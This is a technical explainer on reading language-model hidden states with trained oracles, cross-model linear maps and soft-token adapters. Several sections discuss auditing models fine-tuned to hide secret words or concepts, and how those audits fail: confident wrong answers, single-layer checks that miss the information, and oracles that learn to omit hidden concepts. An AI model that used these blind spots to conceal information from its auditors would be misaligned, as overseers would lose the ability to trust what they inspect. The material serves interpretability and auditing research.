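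An oracle given a state for every token could reconstruct the text and answer from that, without using any other information in the states. To discourage this, two-thirds of the yes-or-no examples supply only one state, from near the end of the text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one GPU.

### Norm-matched addition

After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues rescale the donor's vector $v$ to the length of the placeholder's own state $h$, and add the two:

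$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 200)$. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$, and adding $h$ gives $(3, 9)$.

The length of the result depends on the angle $\theta$ between $h$ and $v$. Both parts of the sum have length $\lVert h\rVert$, so

$$\lVert h'\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\lVert h\rVert^2\cos\theta + \lVert h\rVert^2,$$

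and therefore

$$\lVert h'\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}.$$

In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.8, so the length of $h'$ is $5\sqrt{3.6} \approx 9.5$, which matches the length of $(3, 9)$. When $h$ and $v$ are at right angles, $h'$ is $\sqrt 2$ times as long as $h$, and it can never be more than twice as long. Because the two parts are equally long, $h'$ points halfway between them, unless they are opposite and cancel out.

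The original length of $v$ does not affect the result. With $v = (0, 2)$ or $v = (0, 0.02)$, the sum would still be $(3, 9)$. One oracle can therefore accept states from any layer, and even SAE features, without the search for a good scale that models without this training need.

But the length can carry information, especially when $v$ is the difference between two states. Suppose someone subtracts the original model's state from a fine-tuned model's state to find out what fine-tuning changed. A difference of length 0.1 and one of length 50 in the same direction give the oracle identical input, so its output can't depend on the size of the change. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, the rule still scales the tiny difference up to the same length as a large one.

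Rescaling also leaves the proportions within $v$ unchanged. If the layer's mean has length 60 and the part specific to this token has length 80, their ratio is still 60 to 80 after rescaling, so the oracle has to learn to discount the mean. Massive activations would still account for nearly all of a vector's length.

### Why Karvonen and colleagues stopped replacing the state

LatentQA replaces the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles this way, the norm of the placeholder's state before the injection point grew abnormally large. It increased 20-fold during training when they injected after the first layer. It increased 100,000-fold when they injected after the second layer, in all three families of open models. Switching to norm-matched addition fixed the problem.

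A plausible reason is that nothing in the training penalised the growth. Replacement discards the state that the early layers computed at the placeholder, so the length of that state can't directly affect the answer. Other tokens may attend to it before the replacement, but attention uses a normalised copy. With norm-matched addition, a longer $h$ makes $h'$ longer. Later layers would then change its direction less, the answers would presumably get worse, and training would shorten $h$ again. This would explain why the growth went unchecked, but not what started it or why it was so much greater after the second layer.

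Replacement can still work, as in the version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, which replaces the state after the first layer with a vector scaled to a fixed length. Unlike the others, this version also trains all the model's weights and uses only one source layer, so its results don't show which injection rule is better.

Karvonen and colleagues compared only two injection points, after the first layer and after the second. They suspected that LoRA could integrate a vector more easily a little further from the embeddings than the first layer, which Pan and colleagues had found best. In Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer lowered the training loss by about 10%, and injecting after the first layer gave scores 1% to 11% lower on three tests. In the two smaller models, the training loss was about the same for both layers. Either layer is early enough to limit the placeholder contamination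 seen with Patchscopes.

### Which source layers an oracle can read

On yes-or-no questions, the oracles performed about equally well with states from all three training depths. They also did well at 33% and 66% depth, which weren't in the training data, but much worse at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues think this is likely because early states may contain less of the relevant information and are also unlike the states the oracles trained on. Depths of 33% and 66% lie between the training depths, so their states are probably more similar to the training states.

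Training another oracle on states from 10% depth would help separate the two reasons. If it still failed, unfamiliar input couldn't be the main cause.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) later made a similar comparison in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*. In their game, a donor model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word from the donor's hidden states. The experiment covered every source layer in four models, with 100 samples per layer.

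In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was at chance below layer 28, even though the oracle had trained on states from layer 16. Accuracy was highest from about layer 37 to layer 58, a range that extends well past the deepest training layer, 48. The secret word's absence from the early layers therefore explains the low accuracy there better than unfamiliar input does. Some mismatch is still possible, because the training states came from the original model and not from the one with the secret. The result is also weak evidence about yes-or-no questions, which need different information.

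The choice of depth mattered more on harder tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the source layer from 50% to 75% depth, accuracy fell on three tests in which the donor model hides something, while yes-or-no accuracy stayed high. Torrielli and colleagues found the secret word readable from about 24% to 50% depth in Gemma-2-9B, which fits this drop, since Karvonen and colleagues used the same model in two of the three tests. But 50% isn't the best depth in every model. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at 50% depth and 41% at 75%. An auditor who tries only one layer may therefore conclude that a model hides nothing when the information is readable at another layer.

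### Comparison with untrained patching

Karvonen and colleagues used the original model, without fine-tuning, as a baseline for reading injected vectors, and called this Patchscopes. Comparing the trained model with this baseline shows what training adds, but the strongest form of Patchscopes would also use a prompt suited to an untrained model and possibly a search over target layers.

On seven sets of yes-or-no questions held out from training, the baseline scored close to chance and the oracles did clearly better. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the baseline probably failed because of the prompt's format, not because it couldn't use the vectors at all. As with the trained shift in Pepper and colleagues' adapters, it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from a better fit and how much from learning how to answer.

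Another test rules out the possibility that the receiving model answers from its own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned donor models on biographies of 100 invented people, with randomly shuffled facts such as their favourite food and sport. They gave the donor only a person's name and asked the oracle for the facts. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so apart from lucky guesses it had to rely on the hidden states. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%.

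It's unclear how high these scores could be. The donor models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. They may retrieve the facts only when they generate a familiar kind of answer, in which case the states at the name would contain little for an oracle to read.

Karvonen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an oracle and an untrained method with tuned settings, using differences between hidden states. They fine-tuned models on ordinary chat mixed with risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice. They then recorded how fine-tuning had changed the hidden states on an unrelated request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and passed the differences to the oracle. An auditing program used the oracle's descriptions to work out the topic of the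 fine-tuning.

The rival method combined Patchscopes with steering, which adds the difference to the model's states as it generates text. This method needed around 100 trial outputs to find a good scale, and worked best when it pushed the model close to incoherence. Both methods averaged 2 points out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. The oracle's advantage was that it needed no tuning. It had also never trained on differences, which mostly lack the mean of ordinary states, so it seems to tolerate at least this change in its input.

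Training on inserted vectors isn't enough. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data did poorly on both the invented people and the secret words, and adding the other training tasks brought large gains. Those tasks also added many more examples, but a separate test fixed the total at 400,000. In that test, most scores improved when 60% of the examples involved predicting neighbouring text instead of answering labelled questions, so the variety of training tasks matters as well as the amount of data.

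### Confident wrong answers

An oracle tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because its training examples always have an answer and it never learns to express doubt. Its fluency makes this hard to notice. According to Torrielli and colleagues, an earlier study by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks and found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check.

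Torrielli and colleagues tested several ways to estimate whether an oracle's answer is right. They used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Without the injected states, an oracle's input would be the same for every word, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

The simplest method was to have the oracle rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, the researchers took 20 answers to the same question and used the share that matched the most common answer. In forced choice, they computed the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer and picked the most likely. The table shows accuracy and how well each confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The separation score is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, so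 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Separation, written rating | Separation, agreement of 20 answers | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

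The written confidence ratings were useless because the Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 almost every time and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Ordinary chat models also tend to overstate their confidence in writing, so the injection probably doesn't cause this. Agreement among answers is much more informative, and it works when the possible answers aren't known in advance. In one example with the secret word "blue", the oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer at 100, but agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

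Forced choice also shows why many free-text answers fail. At least 98% of the wrong answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question it was asked. In 32% to 48% of these cases, depending on the oracle, forced choice picked the correct word, compared with 5% for random guessing. So the vector often carried enough information to identify the word, but the oracle gave more generic words a higher probability.

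Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown secret won't have. All four oracles follow Karvonen and colleagues' training recipe, and the secret words are an artificial test. Accuracy varied about tenfold across the secret words, so an average over 20 words may not predict how well an oracle reads some other concept.

### Telling a poor fit from a trained habit

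A wrong answer can have at least three causes. The content may be absent from the donor's state. It may be present, but in a vector the oracle can't process. Or the oracle may process the vector but leave the content out of its answer because of what it learned in training. Rescaling the vector or choosing a better target layer can help with the second problem, but the third requires different training data or another way of extracting the answer.

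Linear probes can help tell whether the fit or the training is at fault. If a probe finds the content in the donor's state but not in the oracle's later states, the fit is the likely problem. If it finds the content in both and the oracle still doesn't mention it, the training is more likely at fault. Forced choice provides similar evidence without a probe, as it did for the secret words.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes an error of the last kind. An oracle trained on states from a model that hides a particular concept can become worse at reporting that concept while still reporting others. Probes could still identify the concept from the oracle's own hidden states, so a better-fitting vector would not have solved the problem. When the researchers removed the fine-tuning from some of the oracle's middle layers, the correct word became more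 likely again.

The cause might be related to how an oracle learns to ignore a layer's mean. The mean is present in every training vector and never helps distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle does best to discount it. A concept present in all the training states but in none of the correct answers would be similarly unhelpful. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments don't establish this mechanism.

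Bersia and Gaintseva's study covers five concepts in one model, Qwen3-8B. The probes on the donor's states may have partly detected which fine-tuned model a state came from rather than the concept itself. The paper describes adding the vector unscaled at layer 18, which differs from the original recipe, so other oracles may not have the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues train their open-model oracles only on states from the original model and then apply them to fine-tuned versions. In Bersia and Gaintseva's tests, oracles trained this way generally read the hidden concepts better than those trained on the model under examination, even though they had not been trained on that model's states.

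## Patching between models of one family with a linear map

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of its donor, so the two models share a coordinate system. A larger model from the same family has a different coordinate system, usually with more dimensions. An adapter therefore has to convert the donor's hidden states before the larger model can use them. The simplest such adapter is an affine map.

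### Model stitching in image networks

Researchers first joined networks this way in image recognition. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak built on model stitching, a 2015 method by Lenc and Vedaldi. They took the first layers of one trained network and the last layers of another, froze both, and trained only a small linear layer between them. The stitching penalty is how much higher the combined network's error is than the error of the network that supplied the last layers.

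Joining networks that differed only in their random starting weights raised error by up to 3%. Joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them raised it by up to 5%. When the first layers came from an untrained network, the increase was large, especially if they replaced many layers, so the stitching layer couldn't have learned the task by itself.

A low penalty shows that the first network's states contain what the second one needs, in a form a linear layer can extract. It doesn't measure the rest of the state. Bansal and colleagues see this as a strength, because a stitching layer can ignore useless coordinates that would distort other measures of similarity. It's a drawback for someone trying to read a hidden state, who may want information that the second network doesn't need. For example, a network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to detect that a picture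 shows a dog, but not that the dog is old.

The receiving layers may get an abnormal input even when accuracy is high. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when states from a late layer of one network were fed into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the stitching layer between the networks finds an input that differs from the normal one but still produces the right output. A late state already separates the categories well, so the stitching layer only needs to find one workable pattern per category.

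Most work on language models avoids this shortcut by training the map to reproduce the receiving model's own hidden states, but fitting it by least squares introduces shrinkage.

### Patchscopes with a larger receiving model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated two of their 2024 tests by patching from a smaller model into a larger one, from Vicuna 7B to 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to 12B. For the next-token test, they fitted affine maps between the two models' layers and patched the converted states into the token-identity prompt. Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Patching between layers at matching positions consistently gave better results, and patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

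These are the highest values in grids of more than 1,000 layer pairs. Picking the best pair matters less here than in the attribute test, where an example counted as a success if any layer worked. With 2,000 passages, as in the same-model test, chance would move a precision of 0.7 by only about one percentage point, so the selection can't have raised it much. But the test only shows that information about the next word survives the conversion.

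In the second test, models described people and things using states from the first ten layers. Descriptions of Vicuna 7B's states generally matched Wikipedia better when the 13B model wrote them, for both popular and rare subjects. Using the larger model did not help in Pythia, where the 12B model was worse than the 6.9B model at describing its own states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this may be because the 12B model favours generating output over taking in context. The gain in Vicuna could therefore come from the 13B model knowing more and writing better descriptions, without extracting more information from the 7B model's states.

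The paper is unclear about whether this test used a map. One table lists it among the methods that need training data for mappings, but another gives its configuration without a map, which by that table's convention means the identity. The identity is impossible here because the smaller models' states have 4,096 coordinates and the larger ones' have 5,120, so the states must have been converted, most likely with the same kind of affine map. The configuration pairs layers by number, so layer 10 of 32 goes to layer 10 of 40.

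### Training maps in both directions

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied such maps in more detail. For a smaller model $A$ and a larger model $B$, they trained one affine map upwards and one downwards:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = W_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = W_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow.$$

The training loss has four parts, each a squared error averaged over coordinates:

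$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L ={}& \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A)\\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)), h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)), h_B).\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms make each converted state resemble the other model's state for the same token. The last two, with $\alpha = 1$, push the maps to undo each other. The training text was 180,000 samples of ordinary web pages, without special tokens.

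To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the first layers of one model, converted the hidden states, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. The table shows the average negative log probability of the next token, so lower is better.

| Donor and receiving model | Stitched | Donor alone | Receiving model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 3.99 | 3.60 | 3.14 |
| Pythia 160M to 70M | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.60 |
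| GPT-2 small to medium | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium to small | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B to 2B | 2.73 | 2.36 | 2.52 |

In all six cases, the stitched model predicts worse than either model alone. The gap is largest from Gemma 2B to 9B, where the stitched model's perplexity is about 2.5 times that of the 9B model. Yet when Chen and colleagues converted the 2B model's states into the 9B model's space and back, the 2B model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. The converted vectors therefore still contain nearly all the information the 2B model uses, but the 9B model's layers use it poorly.

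The last two loss terms may explain part of this. They reward the upward map for keeping information recoverable, even if that information lies along directions the larger model does not use. A successful round trip is therefore weak evidence that the receiving model can use a converted state.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The two maps can also carry a whole sparse autoencoder from $A$ to $B$. Besides its direction $w_i$, each feature has a detector $e_i$, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The new direction in $B$ is $W_\uparrow w_i$. To find the new detector, convert a state of $B$ down and apply the old detector:

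$$e_i^\top(W_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) = (W_\downarrow^\top e_i)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The detector therefore becomes $W_\downarrow^\top e_i$. The forward map transforms directions added to a state, while the transpose of the reverse map transforms directions used to read a state. The maps' constant terms affect only the SAE's offsets.

Without further training, the transferred SAEs were usable but much worse than the originals. Unexplained variance rose from 21% to 42% between the Gemma models and from 11% to 39% between the GPT-2 models. Part of the loss is unavoidable because a linear map from 2,304 coordinates to 3,584 reaches at most 2,304 dimensions, and the transferred SAE loses any features outside them. However, in Pythia, starting a new SAE's training from the transferred one reduced computation by 30% to 50% at high levels of explained variance.

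Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M for eight yes-or-no classification datasets and applied them to converted states from Pythia 160M. When the probes used the whole state, their average accuracy was close to that of probes trained directly on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few SAE features clearly beat probes that used random features on most datasets, but did poorly on those about code and language. Retraining restored their accuracy, so the transferred features still contained the information and only the probes' weights were wrong.

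### Steering a model into another language

Steering tests whether a converted vector has the right effect in the receiving model. Chen and colleagues subtracted the average state on English tokens from the average on tokens of a foreign language, and used the resulting direction to make Gemma answer English prompts in that language. To transfer the direction, they multiplied it by the map's matrix and rescaled it to length 1. They then measured the usual strength of the component along this direction when the receiving model processes text in that language, and set the component to that value. This corrects the scale, so the map only has to get the direction right.

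The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language for some of the 20 languages tested.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
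| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The 9B model's own vectors failed for several languages, including French, so their average success rate looks closer to that of the transferred vectors than it should. In the ten languages where the model's own vectors worked at least 20% of the time, they averaged 58% and the transferred vectors averaged 20%.

Greek is the most informative case. Each model has its own direction that reliably produces Greek, but the 2B model's direction does almost nothing after conversion to the 9B space. The map is probably the cause, because a matrix learns little about directions that seldom vary in its training data, as with the adapters trained on topic vectors. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are common in the web text, which is mostly English.

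Steering vectors for instructions about answer format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, just after special tokens that the maps had never seen in training. The same problem could affect anyone who reads a hidden state at the end of a chat prompt. Some of the instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy.

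### Which features survive

To compare structural and semantic features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature structural if it was active in every version of a sentence and semantic if it was active in only some. A feature for the last comma in a list, for instance, is structural. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to next-token prediction in the receiving model correlated with its contribution in the donor.

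Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues point out that structural features are active more often and therefore account for more of the variance, so minimising squared error favours them. The classification is noisy, since a feature for the word "But" also counts as structural if the rewriting keeps that word.

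This gives some experimental support to the worry that a least-squares map can match most of the variance and still lose information found only in the context, such as the fact that Paris is a dog.

### Pairing layers when depths differ

The map also depends on which layers it connects. The simplest rule is to take the same fraction of depth. In one version, the donor layer for receiving layer $\ell_B$ is

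$$\ell_A = \left\lfloor \frac{L_A}{L_B}\,\ell_B \right\rfloor,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers of layers and the brackets mean rounding down. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42. Receiving layer 33 gives $26 \times 33/42 = 20.4$, so its partner is layer 20.

Chen and colleagues instead measured the fit by comparing one layer of the smaller model with every layer of the larger one, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the high-variance directions of each layer, finds the combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two models, and averages those correlations. The table compares their layer choices with two fixed rules. Each layer number is the number of layers already run.

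| Models | Layer in smaller model | Same fraction of depth | Highest SVCCA | Same distance from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 | 32 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 36 of 42 |

In Gemma, the measured choice of layer is almost the same as the equal-depth choice. In the two older pairs, the measured layer is earlier than the equal-depth one, which would make sense if some early processing takes a similar number of layers in both models, regardless of their total depth.

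A third option is to fit a map for every pair of layers and keep the pair that gives the best readouts. This takes a lot of compute, since Gemma 2B and 9B have 1,092 layer pairs. The chosen pair also needs to be tested on fresh examples.

Pairing layers at equal relative depth and fitting the map by least squares can both favour token-level content. The pairing assumes that both models reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of their layers. If the larger model works out a passage's meaning relatively late, the map is fitted from donor states in the smaller model that already contain the meaning to receiving states in the larger model that mostly represent the word. Keeping the meaning then does little to reduce the least-squares error, so the fitted map may discard it.

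A fit measured by explained variance gives most weight to whatever varies most. In an invented example, 90% of the variance in the receiving states concerns the token and 10% concerns its context. One layer pair predicts 95% of the token variance and 20% of the context variance, for a total of $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 20 = 87.5\%$. Another predicts 85% and 70%, for a total of 83.5%. The first pair has the better fit, but the second predicts 3.5 times as much of the context variance. SVCCA gives less weight to variance after it has chosen its directions, but it can still drop a low-variance distinction when choosing them.

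A grid search picks the pair of layers that scores best on its test. If that test is next-token prediction, as in Patchscopes, the chosen pair may work poorly for describing a story. Testing with questions about context would avoid this.

A map can also combine several donor layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rebuild each receiving layer from an input-dependent weighted mixture of all the donor's layers. It was tested on 42 ordered pairs from seven models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The learned weights mostly followed depth, but each receiving layer drew on a band of neighbouring donor layers. On one nearest-neighbour retrieval score, models of comparable size reached 0.833 with learned mixtures and 0.727 when layers were matched by equal depth. Restricting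 the mixture to a single donor layer lowered every retrieval score.

Mixing donor layers with fixed weights based on a similarity measure scored 0.544, worse than pairing layers at equal depth, so measuring similarity doesn't guarantee a better pairing. Mixing also makes results harder to interpret, because a readout from several donor layers no longer shows which layer held the information.

### Steering vectors between model families

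Models from different families also differ in their training data and vocabulary, which makes it harder to match their hidden states with a linear map. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering vectors in both directions between each pair of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used layers at about 44% depth and fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, with a penalty on large weights.

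They tested steering vectors and probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Each steering vector was the average hidden state for one class, such as true answers, minus the average for the other, such as false answers. They converted the steering vectors with the forward map and the probes with the transpose of the reverse map, as in the SAE transfer.

Typical hidden-state norms at these layers are about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker rescaled each direction to length 1 and set the size of the push relative to the receiving state's norm. A stronger push can also look more effective just because it disrupts the model more. To control for this, they measured how much each vector changed next-token predictions on neutral text, and compared all vectors at strengths that caused the same small change.

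Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. As controls, Sadeghi and Becker swapped the two conversion rules, replaced the map with a rotation-like one, and permuted the concept labels. They conclude that probes and steering vectors transfer well only under their respective rules.

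The count makes the difference between probes and steering vectors look more certain than it is. The 12 comparisons share three models, so they aren't independent. Nine were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance. The receiving models' own probes were nearly perfect, which compresses the differences between probes. On a scale without that ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine comparisons.

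The steering result is more relevant to patched readouts than the probe result, because steering, like patching, puts a converted vector into the receiving model's computation. A transferred probe only measures a state that the receiving model produced itself. Steering is still an easier test than patching. Like SAEVerbalizer, it adds the converted vector to a state that already has a normal mean, whereas a patched hidden state's mean has to come from the map.

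The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from this poorer fit and not from a real difference between the models. Fitting a map partly on texts about the concept might recover the lost effect, but the map could then learn the concept from those texts instead of translating what the donor represents.

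## One trained reader for several model families: the Universal Activation Verbalizer

An affine map turns one hidden state into one hidden state of another model, so researchers have to choose a layer in each model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) always inserts its input before the receiving model's first layer, so only the donor model's layer has to be chosen. Its adapter turns a single hidden state into 64 soft tokens, which are vectors that stand in for word embeddings. The receiving model then answers questions about the state as if the soft tokens were a passage of text. One receiving model can read hidden states from donor models in several families, but it needs a separate adapter for each layer examined in each donor.

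### From one vector to 64 soft tokens

In the main experiment, the donor is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the source layer is 27, and the receiving model is Qwen3-4B. The adapter follows the Q-Former, a design for connecting image networks to language models.

1. A matrix and a constant shift turn the donor's 4,096 coordinates into eight vectors of 2,560 coordinates each, the width of Qwen3-4B.
2. LayerNorm brings these eight vectors to a standard scale.
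3. Sixty-four learned query vectors, the same for every input, gather information from the eight vectors through two blocks of attention and MLP layers.
4. A final LayerNorm sets the scale of the 64 results, which enter the receiving model as soft tokens.

The normalisation removes most of the effect of the donor's norm, and the constant terms can correct the mean. The rest of the adapter has to handle orientation. The first matrix has about 84 million of the adapter's 241 million parameters, and the attention blocks have nearly all the others. An affine map between the same two widths would have about 10 million parameters.

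Inserting the input before the receiving model's first layer gives every donor layer the same target, so there is no grid of layer pairs to search. It also leaves no trace of a placeholder and lets all of that model's layers process the input. But the adapter's task is harder, because a state from layer 27 may combine a whole passage in one vector, whereas the first layer normally receives one vector per token, with no context mixed in. A middle layer would accept such a combined vector, but for the first layer the adapter has to expand it into something more like a text.

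### Two training stages

In the first stage, the receiving model is frozen and the adapter learns to make it reproduce the source text. For a state at position $i$, with soft tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}\log p\,(t_j \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,\; t_0,\dots,t_{j-1}),$$

the average negative log probability of each token of the text up to that position. The training texts come from 17 sources, including Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, news, tweets and requests to chatbots. None is longer than 64 tokens.

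The second stage trains the adapter further, along with LoRA corrections to the receiving model, on about 950,000 questions and answers. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote these from the texts. Questions about Wikipedia passages ask for one fact and refer to the subject only as "this person" or "this place". The other questions ask for things like a text's topic, tone or gist. Skipping the first stage made the final answers worse on every measure.

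The paper also tests adapter-only transfer, a variant that needs less compute. It completes both training stages with one donor, then freezes the receiving model and its LoRA corrections and trains only a new adapter for a second donor. This tests whether the receiving model can reuse what it has learned about answering such questions.

The donor's states can be computed in advance, so the donor doesn't have to stay in memory during training. Training Qwen3-4B to read a 12-billion-parameter donor took 14.3 GPU-hours for one pass through both stages, compared with 33.6 for training the donor to read its own states.

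### What a larger adapter adds

The paper compares Q-Former adapters with plain MLPs, some of which pass the state through a narrow bottleneck layer. The adapter produces 64 soft tokens unless the table lists a different number.

| Adapter | Adapter parameters | LoRA parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, bottleneck of 1,024 | 195M | 132M | 1.680 |
| MLP, bottleneck of 2,048 | 367M | 132M | 1.682 |
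| MLP, bottleneck of 3,072 | 540M | 132M | 1.688 |
| MLP, no bottleneck | 860M | 132M | 1.674 |
| MLP, 8 soft tokens | 100M | 132M | 1.683 |
| MLP, 16 soft tokens | 163M | 132M | 1.692 |
| MLP, 128 soft tokens | 1,044M | 132M | 1.741 |
| Q-Former, 1 block | 163M | 33M | 1.682 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks | 399M | 33M | 1.686 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 16 context vectors | 483M | 33M | 1.676 |
| Q-Former, 2 blocks | 241M | 132M | 1.639 |

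Neither bottlenecks nor more soft tokens improved results. The version with 128 soft tokens had over a billion parameters and the highest loss. Among the Q-Former adapters, the one with the larger LoRA correction performed best, and the paper concludes from this that adapting the receiving model matters more than deepening the adapter.

This is weak evidence, because the best version also used a lower learning rate for its adapter. The MLP versions had equally large LoRA corrections and didn't benefit in the same way, although most of them used a different learning rate too. The differences in loss are also small, with the best equivalent to about 5.1 equally likely choices per token and the worst to 5.7.

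The size of the receiving model has a clearer effect. The next table gives results for the same Llama states with different receiving models. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, and BERTScore compares the words' embeddings, so paraphrases can also score well.

| Receiving model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
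| Llama-3.1-8B, reading itself | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Llama reads its own states only slightly better than a Qwen model of similar size does, and the larger Qwen model reads them better than both. But a larger model can also supply more of an answer from its own knowledge.

### Results by task

The test set has 1,500 questions: 700 about facts, 593 about things like topic or tone (which the paper calls classification) and 207 about gist. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, with Qwen3-4B as both the donor and the receiving model in every row.

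| Method | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV, both stages | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.273 | 0.254 |
| UAV, receiving model adapted on Llama | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.260 |
| LatentQA | 0.264 | 0.200 | 0.269 | 0.235 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.270 | 0.129 | 0.239 | 0.198 |
| Patchscopes, untrained | 0.109 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 0.065 |
| SelfIE, untrained | 0.106 | 0.019 | 0.101 | 0.064 |

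All the trained methods score nearly the same on classification, so the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) gets most of its lead from its scores on facts. Its overall lead over LatentQA is 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.028. The lead disappears when Llama is the donor, where LatentQA scores 0.285, compared with 0.286 for UAV when Llama reads itself and 0.274 when Qwen3-4B reads it. The Activation Oracle's low score on facts may also be specific to Qwen, since it scored 0.263 on facts with Llama. The untrained methods had one fixed target layer and hadn't learned the style of the reference answers, which lowers any overlap score.

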